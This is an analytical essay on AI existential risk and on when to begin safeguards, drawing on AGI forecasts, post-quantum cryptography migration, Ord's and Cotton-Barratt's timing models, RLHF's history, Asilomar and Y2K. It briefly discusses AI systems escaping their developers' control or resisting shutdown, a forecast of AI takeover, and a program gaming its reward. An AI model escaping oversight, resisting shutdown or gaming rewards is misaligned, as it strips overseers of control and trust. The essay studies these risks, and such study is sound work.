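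The early steps of gradual disempowerment have barely begun in most firms. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three years. Gradual disempowerment also requires AI that can replace people in nearly all important work, which is close to the definition of AGI. The scenario is therefore mostly a forecast of what AGI would do, whereas Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's paths start from AI that already exists.

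### Whether such risks are existential

Someone could object that these accounts make any harm sound existential if it comes at the start of a long enough chain of events. Whether the harm counts as existential depends largely on the final outcome. Swoboda and colleagues prefer a definition limited to extinction, which would exclude some of the outcomes in these accounts. Ord's definition also includes unrecoverable collapse and permanent dystopia, so it covers both Kasirzadeh's collapse and the loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe, provided that people could never recover.

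It is hard to show that a collapse would be permanent. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, but the survivors' descendants rebuilt. A collapse of the power grids would also shut down the AI systems that had helped to cause it. It is easier to argue that gradual disempowerment would be permanent, because the institutions that no longer needed people would still exist and would still be more powerful than them.

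The harms that lead to an existential catastrophe may not themselves be existential. A scam that uses a faked voice harms its victim, and many such scams together are an existential risk factor if they destroy the trust that people need in an emergency. Calling each scam an existential risk hides this difference and does not help an official decide whether to spend money on fraud or on pandemics. The official would need some idea of how much reducing fraud lowers the chance of a collapse, which nobody has measured.

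The accumulative accounts establish that the absence of a superintelligence is not enough to rule out an existential risk from AI today. But they shift the subject somewhat, from AGI to AI in general.

### Whether AGI has arrived

OpenAI began releasing its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. That month Expansión published an article headlined *AGI has arrived*, though it reported that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed the claim.

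Much of the argument was about ARC-AGI-3, a test of small, unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for Astra on the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with a harness that used features OpenAI designed to manage the information the model works with. The Next Web ran the headline *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. OpenAI said that Astra had saturated the test, while the foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

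The higher score is a fair guide to what a company can do with Astra, since companies also put software around the models they use. The lower score is better for comparing Astra with its rivals. Neither shows that Astra could do all of a lawyer's or biologist's job.

Whether Astra is AGI therefore depends on the definition, so Marcus and an enthusiast could agree about everything it can do and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Astra probably meets the loose definition that Swoboda and colleagues use, as do some older models. The Indian Express sets a higher standard, AI that outperforms humans on most tasks. If AGI must do nearly all human cognitive work, AI research is a good test, and the evidence from late 2026 suggests that AI had not passed it. People still directed the research at Anthropic, and OpenAI was still trying to build an AI researcher, which it hoped to have by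 March 2028.

Whether a system counts as AGI is also a poorer guide to its danger than it seems. A system that could do any office job might be unable to escape from its developer's computers or to keep running once people tried to shut it down, while one that was useless at most jobs could still be excellent at designing pathogens. For existential risk, it is more useful to ask whether a system has these dangerous abilities than whether it is AGI.

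### The reply from present capabilities

*MIT Technology Review* took up that question in September 2026. According to Business Today, one contributor argued that there is no realistic path from present AI capabilities to the death of everyone. Another was more cautious, because some developments once dismissed as speculative have become more plausible as AI has improved.

Killing everyone would be difficult, as Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* argues. A pandemic that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 800,000 survivors. Business Today reports that today's systems are far from being able to cause extinction, but that they are not yet consistently trustworthy, adequately monitored or fully controllable.

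The reply works well against anyone who thinks that AGI has arrived and could therefore kill everyone now. If no existing system can do that, it hardly matters whether one of them counts as AGI. The reply works less well against Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, because in their account people kill with weapons they already have, and AI only makes them more likely to do so. The contributor could answer that AI would not be the cause of deaths in a nuclear war, but this is a disagreement about how to describe the risk, and the same people would be at risk under either description.

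Amodei could fully accept the reply, since he is worried about systems that do not exist yet. The reply also applies to only one moment, and outsiders cannot easily check whether it holds for the newest systems. By the end of October, Anthropic had finished training three more models that it had not released and that METR knew only by codename.

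## How much time is left and how much is needed

Nobody knows how close the newest models are to being dangerous, but people still have to decide when to start on safeguards. Cryptographers have had a similar problem for more than a decade. They must protect secrets against a quantum computer that could break current encryption, without knowing when one will be built. They have a simple way to compare the time they have with the time they need.

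### The comparison cryptographers make

Public-key cryptography lets strangers exchange secrets over the internet and lets a phone check that an update came from its maker. A powerful enough quantum computer could break the public-key methods in wide use, because it would use quantum physics to solve certain problems far faster than ordinary computers can. Nobody has publicly shown a quantum computer that powerful.

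Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that organisations must replace these methods before the machine arrives, and sooner still where data has to stay secret for a long time. Mosca's inequality expresses this with three numbers. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years the replacement takes, and z the number of years until a code-breaking computer exists. People should worry if

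x + y > z.

The secrecy period matters because spies can copy encrypted messages now and keep them until a computer can decrypt them, a tactic known as "harvest now, decrypt later". Suppose a hospital needs ten years to replace its encryption, its records must stay private for ten years, and such a computer arrives in fifteen. The hospital will finish five years before the computer arrives, but a thief who copied a record sent under the old encryption in year nine can read it in year fifteen, four years before its secrecy period ends.

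Replacing cryptographic methods is slow. The American standards agency NIST called for new methods in December 2016. It accepted 69 submissions for the first round, according to its *Workshops and Timeline*. It announced its first choices in July 2022 and published three standards in August 2024, nearly eight years after the call. Companies then have to build the methods into products, and customers have to buy and install them. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports that past changes of this kind took 10 to 20 years after standardisation.

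NIST set out the remaining dates in October 2026 in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). American agencies must protect key exchange in their most sensitive systems by the end of 2030, and digital signatures in those systems by the end of 2031. *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (Help Net Security, 2026) explains that the old methods will remain available at the user's own risk after 2030, and that NIST will prohibit them after 2035. If agencies keep to this schedule, the whole change will have taken about nineteen years from the call for proposals.

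NIST therefore tells organisations to treat the work as a "current operational priority", although the computer that makes it necessary does not exist. But in October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the American government, reported that none of 24 major agencies had fully dealt with all three of the steps it examined: listing vulnerable systems, estimating the cost and testing the new methods.

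Meanwhile the deadline may be getting closer. Eugenia Lostri, a security policy analyst at Google, told congressional staff in November that recent advances could greatly reduce the size of the quantum computer needed. Google has set itself a target of 2029, according to MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Federal Agencies to Move Faster on Quantum Defenses*. Waiting can also make the work longer. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) quotes a National Security Agency warning that some equipment bought without the new protections may have to be replaced at high cost, because its owners cannot easily update it.

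### Lead time and arrival time

AGI has no obvious counterpart to the stored messages, so the secrecy period drops out and the comparison is simpler. Let L be the lead time of a safeguard and T the arrival time of AI able to cause an existential catastrophe, both in years from today. Work that starts today fails if T comes before L. If people wait d years, it fails if T comes before L + d. Waiting therefore adds this much to the chance of being too late:

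P(L ≤ T < L + d).

As an illustration, suppose the safeguard takes eight years, about as long as NIST took to reach its first standards, and people are considering a five-year delay. Suppose also that dangerous AI has the same chance of arriving each year until it arrives. If the median arrival is m years away, the chance that it arrives within t years is 1 − (1/2)^(t/m).

| Median arrival | Too late if work starts today | Too late if work starts in 5 years | Share of the chance of success lost by waiting |
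|---|---|---|---|
| 24 years | 21% | 31% | 13% |
| 12 years | 37% | 53% | 25% |
| 4 years | 75% | 89% | 58% |

If the median is 24 years, the safeguard will probably be ready in time even after the delay. Someone with a more pressing use for the money could reasonably wait, accepting roughly a one in ten chance that the delay makes the work too late.

If the median is four years, an eight-year project that starts today will probably finish too late. Anyone who believes this forecast still has good reason to start at once, because the delay would remove more than half of the remaining chance of finishing in time. They also have reason to look for faster safeguards, since one that took a year would have only a 16% chance of being too late. Slowing AI development would help too. If it doubled the median to eight years, the eight-year project would have an even chance of finishing in time.

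A shorter forecast can make delay less harmful. If the median forecast is one year, an eight-year project will almost certainly finish too late even if it starts now. For this project and this delay, waiting does the most harm when the median is about seven years, where it raises the chance of failure from 55% to 72%.

The assumption of a constant yearly chance also matters, because it puts a fair amount of probability on the next few years even when the median is far away. If the median were still 24 years but dangerous AI could not arrive in the first fifteen, an eight-year project begun in five years would finish in year thirteen, which is still in time. Hanson's forecast is roughly like this. But if dangerous AI were sure to arrive between nine and eleven years from now, the same project would finish in time if it began today but not if it began in five years.

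How much a delay matters depends on how likely the safeguard is to work. If it had a 10% chance of working even when finished on time, the delay in the 24-year case would reduce the chance of protection by about one percentage point instead of about ten. If it could not work at all, its starting date would not matter. The calculation also treats an unfinished safeguard as useless, which understates the value of research that gives partial results.

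Cryptographers know what quantum-resistant encryption has to withstand, but even they cannot be sure that it will. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, discovered by its Claude models, that in theory attacks the mathematics behind two of NIST's standards faster than earlier methods did. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that the advantage appears only with keys far larger than anyone uses. Outside cryptographers still advised organisations to continue switching to quantum-resistant encryption, and to combine methods that rest on different mathematics. People preparing for AGI know much less about what their safeguards will have to withstand.

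### When AGI might arrive

Forecasters differ in the dates they give and in what they are forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the answers of an expert panel surveyed in spring 2026. AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Metaculus is a website where anyone can make a forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for predicting early dates. Ord's *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, reproduces Kokotajlo's estimates from that time alongside Ord's own.

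| Forecast | Event | Early date | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 10% by 2027 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 | AI is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 25% by 2039 | 2050 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | – | October 2032 |
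| Kokotajlo, March 2026 | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 10% by 2027 | 2030 |
| Ord, March 2026 | AI could take over the world if misaligned, and doubles the speed of scientific and technological progress | 10% by 2029 | 2038 |

Ord's event most closely matches the arrival time in the calculation, because he chose it to mark the deadline for making AI safe. The other events could come before or after the danger.

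The experts' median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which they thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, their answers imply a roughly 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The panel's superforecasters, people who have predicted unusually well in the past, also gave 80% and, on the same assumption, a median of 2047.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* finds the Metaculus definition of AGI both too strict and too loose. The definition includes robotics, which lags behind other kinds of AI, but does not require an AI to carry out long projects or reach new scientific insights. The forecasters also seem unusually interested in AI, which may make their dates too early.

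Forecasters have often had to bring their dates forward. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* (If Anyone Builds It) reports that the Metaculus estimate for general AI was 2049 in 2021, 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. In July 2026, about three years later, the estimate was only slightly earlier than 2033. Superforecasters once gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI systems did so in July 2025.

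Forecasts have moved in both directions. Among the forecasters tracked in *a visualization of changing agi timelines 2023 2026* (2026), only one brought his date forward during 2025, but everyone who changed a forecast between January and April 2026 did so. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. It defines an Automated Coder as AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only small further changes.

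After METR found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast in November that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. A company would rather rely on such an AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, had previously put the chance of one arriving before 2029 at 50%. The forecasters published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that these would change the main conclusion.

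Naam disputes such forecasts in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with answers that a computer can check, while real work is messier. Between June and October, the length of research tasks that OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time inside the company grew far more slowly than Kokotajlo's group or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. This is a good reason to distrust extrapolations from benchmarks. It is a weaker objection to the November forecast, which also relies on how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, a company on which Naam has little data. But his argument about benchmarks also applies to part of that forecast's evidence, since METR's index covers easily checked tasks.

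In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi thinks the November forecast moves in the right direction but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also reports that Paul Christiano, whose fear of AI never depended on a sudden jump, now believes an AI takeover could come within 6 to 12 months.

None of this gives a reliable date. The November forecast deserves some weight because it reflects new measurements, but the forecast changed so much in three months that it may change again.

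### How long safeguards take

Rules on AI can take years to take effect. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models until August 2026, more than five years later. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so the last of them will apply more than seven years after the proposal. Illinois enacted a law in 2026 that requires audits of AI developers starting in 2028, and drafting and passing the law took additional time.

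Expertise is also slow to build. Ord recalls that when he met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, and Ord did not know what he meant by the phrase. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments compete for their advice. Ord allows about five years for a book to go from planning to real influence.

These durations could be shorter, because they partly reflect choices. The EU, for example, chose to postpone its high-risk duties. Legislatures can move quickly in an emergency. The British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in less than a week in March 2020, though it could not have trained doctors that fast. Some delay is also useful. In 2022, while NIST was still choosing its standards, the cryptographer Ward Beullens showed that a laptop could break Rainbow, one of the seven finalists, in a weekend. If NIST had chosen faster,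 it might have made Rainbow a standard.

If a government proposed a law at the end of 2026 and it followed the AI Act's schedule, its last duties would apply in the spring of 2034. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance of AGI by then below 25%. Ord's figures imply a chance between 20% and 50% of transformative AI by then. Kokotajlo's estimates from March put 63% of the probability before January 2033 and 76% before January 2037, so on his view the law would probably be too late. He has since moved to earlier dates.

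Nobody knows how long it would take to develop a method of controlling superintelligence, because nobody has completed one. It might take two years or forty, and research could show that the problem is harder than it looked. That uncertainty usually favours an earlier start, since people can stop early if the work goes well but cannot recover years spent waiting.

### The median or an earlier date

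Someone who plans to be ready by the median date accepts an even chance of being too late. Some people who worry about extinction therefore want to treat the date by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving as the deadline. Going by the forecasts of researchers AI Impacts surveyed, this would mean preparing for 2027 instead of 2047.

They have a good reason. Finishing a safeguard ten years early means spending some money too soon, but a safeguard finished a year after a catastrophe is worthless. Engineers design dams to survive rarer floods than those that occur in half of all decades. The 10% date is a sensible target for anything that people can finish quickly, such as an emergency plan or a list of officials to call.

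Ord's 10% date works badly as a deadline for everything. Anyone who planned only by that date, three years away, would abandon a project that takes eight years, even though on Ord's own forecast the project would more likely than not finish in time. Planning by the median can instead lead to starting too late, because a ministry that aims to be ready in 2050 may see no reason to begin a ten-year project before 2040.

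Ord recommends planning with the whole distribution. The middle 80% of his own runs from 3 to 100 years. He gives such a wide range because well-informed people disagree, so anyone with a narrow forecast must assume that equally able people are probably wrong, and because many of those people are very unsure themselves. Kokotajlo's range in March ran from 2027 to some time after 2050, although newspapers usually associated him with a single year.

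The first reason is less convincing if some forecasters have better evidence than others. Ord wrote before METR examined Anthropic's data, and someone persuaded by that evidence should expect an earlier arrival than he did. But new evidence can shift a wide distribution and still leave it wide. In July, Ord told Wiblin (2026) that his median was still 2038 and that he could not rule out transformative AI within nine months.

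Ord warns officials against two ways of misusing uncertainty about timing. One is to pick whichever plausible date is most convenient. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it will not. The other is to wait for experts to agree, which may not happen until the event is so close that only crude responses remain. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that the physicist Leo Szilard could warn the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939, but could not have told it that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years.

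Planning with the whole distribution of possible arrival dates can change what someone does. Ord once thought that AGI was too close for him to write another book. He now puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its value. If the chance were one in two, the book would keep half its value and could still be his best option. He guesses that if a project taking five to ten years was someone's best option before they considered AI's arrival, it remains the best about half the time afterwards.

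Ord still wants people to give early arrival more weight than its probability alone would justify, because society will be least prepared if AI comes soon. He thinks governments and universities do this far too little, but that people who already work on AI risk may do it too much and neglect research fields, organisations and careers that need years to produce results. They may also tie their plans too closely to the companies and politicians who are powerful now. By 2035 the leading AI companies could be different, and the United States will be two presidential terms further on.

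Zvi likewise rejects any plan that would be ready too late for 2027, and any plan that fails if nothing decisive happens that year. Few people can meet both demands alone, but a group can divide the work. An engineer might spend the next six months writing software to monitor the models now in training, while a student starts a doctorate she will finish in 2031.

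## Whether work done before the problem appears is useful

A student who finishes a doctorate on AI safety in 2031 may find that she studied the wrong problem. By then the leading systems might work differently from the ones she learned about, or a company might have solved her problem because its customers wanted a solution. People can compare lead time with arrival time to decide when to start on a safeguard they have already chosen. If they cannot tell which safeguard they will need, starting early gives them more time, but they may waste much of it.

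### Ord's five factors

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), Toby Ord considers when an hour of work against a distant danger achieves the most. He describes one factor that favours waiting and four that favour starting.

Ord uses the term "nearsightedness" for the reason to wait, which is that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, how likely it is and what would help against it. He imagines someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She might later learn that AI was not the greatest danger, or that she had picked the wrong part of the problem. Ordinary AI researchers might have done the same work anyway, or regulation might have achieved more. She would then have achieved more by waiting until the threat was clearer, though nobody could blame her for failing to foresee this.

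The four reasons for starting early are:

- Course setting, which means finding a better direction. A movement that is training specialists for the wrong danger loses much less if it finds out in its second year than in its twentieth.
- Self-improvement, which means gaining lasting abilities, such as a degree, political influence or a well-run organisation. People who gain them earlier can use them for longer.
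- Growth, which means using labour now to have more of it later, by investing money or by recruiting people who will recruit others.
- Serial depth, which means that some work consists of stages that have to come in order. Builders cannot start the tenth storey of a skyscraper before they finish the ninth, however many of them there are.

Ord is least sure about serial depth, because the examples he knew from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

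Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and equally plausible that early work on growth or on finding a better direction could multiply the value of an hour by ten. On those figures, an hour of recruiting could have been worth a hundred hours of technical research. The growth figure is fairly modest, since growth of 10% a year compounds to about elevenfold in 25 years. The research figure is harder to check because it depends on how often early research turns out to be misdirected, and Ord gave no count.

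Ord wanted some people to keep doing research, mainly because some early research can show whether a danger is credible, attract academics to the subject and keep a movement from becoming too abstract to hold its members. His reasoning supports building the kind of capacity that Wiblin wanted people to build before 2050. It is also a milder version of Hanson's claim that controlling a system requires detailed knowledge of it.

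Ord's advice also depended on how much time was left. He relied on a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among the most prominent researchers. That left 25 to 35 years, so he recommended a decade of growth and course setting, followed by more specific research. That decade ended in 2024, and Ord's own median for transformative AI is now 2038. This is close to the survey's earlier date, but it is only about twelve years away, and something that grows by 10% a year will only triple in that time. Anyone who found the argument convincing in 2014 should therefore give more weight to specific research today.

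### Work for an early arrival and work for a late one

Ord compared work done now with work done later. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, compared work people could do now that helps if AGI comes soon with work they could do now that helps if it comes late.

Work that would help if AGI arrives soon can differ a good deal from work that would help if it arrives decades from now. EA Forum's *Timing of existential risk mitigation* gives a parallel from climate change. If the climate does enormous damage within ten years, the cause will probably be an unforeseen feedback, but in the longer run it is more likely to be the steady build-up of emissions. Similarly, someone worried about AGI in five years might look for a way to control systems like today's, while someone worried about AGI in fifty years might recruit students.

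People working now have a special responsibility for preparing for AGI that arrives early, even though an early arrival may be less likely than a late one. Several generations of researchers will have had a chance to make AGI safe if it comes in 2070, but almost nobody else can help if it comes in 2030. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) uses two simple models to examine how much this matters.

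The first step is to work out how the chance of success depends on effort. Nobody knows whether making AGI safe would take ten researcher-years or ten thousand. Suppose the answer is equally likely to lie between 10 and 100, between 100 and 1,000, or between 1,000 and 10,000. Then going from 10 researcher-years to 100 raises the chance of success by a third. Going from 100 to 1,000 also raises it by a third, although it takes ten times as much extra work. In other words, the chance of success rises with the logarithm of the total effort x:

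chance of success = a + b ln x.

The value of one more unit of effort is the slope of this curve, b/x. In the example, one more researcher-year raises the chance of success by about 0.14 percentage points if the total is 100 researcher-years, but by only 0.014 points if the total is 1,000. An hour of work therefore achieves more if few other people end up working on the problem.

Cotton-Barratt defined "soon" as within twenty years, or by 2035, and "later" as the fifty years after that. He asked colleagues at the institute for the ratios he needed. Eight people estimated the first ratio after a discussion, and he collected five estimates of each of the others.

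| Ratio | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AGI comes soon ÷ chance that it comes later | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Relevance of present work if AGI comes soon ÷ its relevance if AGI comes later | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Total work people will do if AGI comes later ÷ total if it comes soon | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
| Work already done for a late arrival ÷ work already done for an early one | 3 | 1 to 10 |

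The second ratio allows for nearsightedness, since people can see a nearby problem more clearly. The third is where the logarithm matters. If people will do ten times as much work in total when AGI comes later, an extra unit is worth a tenth as much there. Multiplying the first three medians gives the value of work for an early arrival relative to work for a late one:

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3.

Extra work for an early arrival was thus about three times as valuable as extra work for a late one, even though, by the median guess, an early arrival was less than a quarter as likely.

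This model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt's second model makes the opposite assumption, that work on each problem grows exponentially from whatever people have already done. Someone who adds 1% to all past work on a problem then makes the total 1% higher at every later date. With logarithmic returns, an extra 1% adds the same amount to the chance of success whether the total is 100 researcher-years or 10,000, so the deadline no longer matters. What matters is how large a share of past work one unit adds. If people have already done three times as much for a late arrival, a unit adds three times as large a share to the work for an early one:

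0.22 × 3 = 0.66.

Counting only growth, work for a late arrival was therefore about one and a half times as valuable as work for an early one. Cotton-Barratt designed the models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. He concluded that neither kind of work was hundreds of times better than the other, and that the results weakly favoured more work for an early arrival.

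Even that conclusion may be too strong for so few guesses. Combining the lowest estimates in the first model gives 0.12, and combining the highest gives 153. The result also depends on using a logarithm. If everybody knew that a safeguard would take exactly 500 researcher-years, the first 400 would not raise the chance of success unless others did the remaining 100.

At least two inputs have clearly changed since 2015. One is the chance that AGI arrives early. If the twenty-year "soon" period starts in 2026, Ord's median of 2038 puts more than half the probability inside it, so the first ratio is above 1 instead of 0.22. Setting that ratio to 1 and keeping the other inputs the same raises the two results to 15 and 3.

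The amount of past work has also changed. Researchers have since done a great deal of safety work on large language models, and this work will help most if AGI comes soon and resembles those models. If they have now done three times as much work for an early arrival as for a late one, the second result falls from 3 to 0.33. The first result also falls, because the total work for an early arrival has increased. AGI now looks more likely to come soon, but work on that possibility is also less neglected, and nobody can say which change matters more without new estimates.

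### Two research programmes from 2017

The history of AI safety research gives some evidence about how hard it is to foresee which early work will be useful. Two programmes that started or became public in 2017 turned out very differently.

The first grew out of a problem in reinforcement learning, in which a program tries various actions and learns from a numerical reward. It is easy to write a reward for winning at Pong but hard to write one for cleaning a table. A program may also find ways to earn the reward without doing what its designer wanted. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, let people's judgements take the place of a written reward. Their method works like this:

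1. The program plays a game or moves a simulated robot.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. A second neural network learns to score behaviour so that its scores predict the person's choices.
4. The program trains to earn high scores while the person goes on comparing new clips.

If one clip's total score is d points higher than the other's, the network predicts a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−d)) that the person will prefer the higher-scoring clip. A lead of one point means a 73% chance, and a lead of two points means 88%.

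People had to judge less than 1% of what the program did. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons produced results nearly as good as training with the true reward. One robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, in under an hour, though nobody had written a reward for backflips. The method did less well on Atari games, and in one of them the program never got past the first level with human feedback. In a further test, a computer replaced the human judge and gave all its feedback at the start. A program trained this way on Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless volleys.

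Christiano and colleagues gave concern about machines with misaligned objectives as one reason for their 2017 work, citing Bostrom and Russell. But they tested their method on Atari games, which are a long way from AGI, and few people at the time expected chatbots to become the leading AI systems soon. If specific research done early usually turns out not to be useful, this work looked likely to be an example.

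Five years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired 40 contractors to write good answers and rank the models' answers, then trained a scoring model on the rankings and used its scores as the reward. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion (parameters are the numbers that training adjusts). On tasks where the answer should have used only the text supplied, the new models invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The new models did not do significantly better on two tests of bias. The method soon became a standard part of training chatbots, including ChatGPT.

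So a method that researchers developed on games later worked on a kind of system they had not tested. The case also supports the claim about serial depth, that some research has to be done in sequence. Christiano and colleagues built on several years of research into learning from preferences, and other researchers adapted the method to summarising text before Ouyang and colleagues used it to train models to follow instructions in general. Adding staff in 2022 could not easily have made up for missing all those stages.

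It is less clear how much the early start reduced the danger. Companies would probably have developed a similar method anyway, because it makes chatbots better products, and Ord lists this as one way early work can lose its value. In that case, the researchers only made the method available sooner, perhaps by a few years. The method also made language models more useful, which may have attracted investment and brought AGI closer. And because it teaches a model to produce answers that people approve of, it becomes less reliable when people cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had matched the model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to human values in general.

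The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) ran the second programme. Nearly all modern AI depends on gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network in many small steps to reduce its errors. The resulting systems are hard to understand, even for their makers. In 2017 MIRI began looking for different foundations for building an AI whose thinking would be easier to follow and align.

In December 2020, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* announced that the institute was moving its main effort away from the project. Nate Soares, its executive director, wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that he and Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their priority. He did not know whether the researchers had gone about it badly, the subject was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. He also thought the work was going too slowly given how soon AGI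 might come. Some of his colleagues still hoped to rescue the project.

MIRI already knew what most of the field was doing and wanted an alternative to it, so the fact that companies went on to build ever larger systems with gradient descent doesn't show that MIRI was nearsighted. A new foundation might have been valuable if the researchers had found one, even with everyone else taking a different approach.

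A more useful difference is how quickly each group could find out it was wrong. Christiano and colleagues worked with existing systems, could see within hours whether a robot had learned to do a backflip, and published their method for others to improve. MIRI was looking for something that did not exist and kept most of its research private, so outsiders could neither correct it nor reuse it. This gives some support to the view that safety research should stay close to real systems. However, two programmes are too few to give a success rate, and people are more likely to remember a widely used method than dozens of little-read papers.

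Early research can be a good investment even if it rarely succeeds, as long as the successes are important enough. The 2017 experiments needed between half an hour and five hours of human feedback for each task, plus the researchers' own time. MIRI spent a little over $7.4 million in all of 2020. A funder with a similar budget could accept many failures for one safeguard that reduced the danger and didn't just improve a product.

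### Asilomar

People who favour early action on AI often cite what biologists did in the 1970s. Researchers had learned to join DNA from different organisms (recombinant DNA), and some feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus could escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg publicly asked scientists everywhere to suspend certain experiments. The following February about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated danger, and that the most dangerous experiments should wait. The American government issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them later as scientists learned that the work was safer than they had feared.

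Grace's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015) examined how closely these events resembled the preparations people were making for AI. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced the study, she wanted to check whether scientists had identified the danger in advance and acted to reduce it. She interviewed two of the conference's organisers, Berg and David Baltimore, and the geneticist George Church.

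Asilomar shows that scientists can agree to restrain themselves before anybody has been hurt. It is also a good example of a reversible precaution, since laboratories lost some months of work and the government could loosen the rules as evidence came in. But Asilomar is weak evidence for starting decades ahead. The biologists already had the technique, knew which experiments worried them, and were acting perhaps months before the possible danger, when dangers are easier to foresee. Nor can anyone point to an epidemic that they prevented, because the danger turned out to be smaller than they thought.

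Their rules also fitted the technology of 1975. *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment*, by an organiser of discussions at a later Asilomar meeting, explains that the original approach largely equated safety with physical containment. That makes sense for a microbe that should never leave the laboratory, but not for a crop or a bacterium designed to clean up polluted soil. The early rules remained useful for the problem they were written to address, but biologists later needed new ones for organisms meant for release.

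Such restraint is also rare. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* finds only six cases that look somewhat similar to AI development. Private groups seem more likely to restrain themselves when:

- the danger is easy to see;
- their field is small;
- journals and respected scientists support them;
- the government might step in if they do nothing.

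Recombinant DNA was a young field at the time of the 1975 Asilomar conference, and many of its leading researchers depended on public grants. The companies that lead AI have hundreds of billions of dollars at stake and compete with foreign rivals, so voluntary restraint would probably be harder for them than it was for the researchers at Asilomar.

The physicist Leo Szilard, whom AI Impacts lists among people who took early action against a risk, acted much further ahead. By 1934, eleven years before the first atomic bomb, he had patented the nuclear chain reaction and anticipated its use in explosives. By 1936 he had persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. The secrecy achieved little, because in December 1938 chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission, the reaction that made a bomb practical, without needing his patent. Szilard had foreseen the danger, but in 1934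 he did not know which discovery he would have to keep secret.

### The year 2000 problem

Many twentieth-century programmers stored years as two digits to save memory. A program that recorded 1999 as "99" would record 2000 as "00" and might treat it as 1900. A bank could then miscalculate interest, or a factory's control system could shut down. Engineers had warned of the fault for years, but most repairs took place in the second half of the 1990s. Governments and companies worldwide spent several hundred billion dollars on the problem, according to common estimates.

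On 1 January 2000 very little went wrong. Some faults got through. In England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from a screening test for Down's syndrome. But power stations kept running and aircraft did not crash, and many people concluded that the experts had raised a false alarm.

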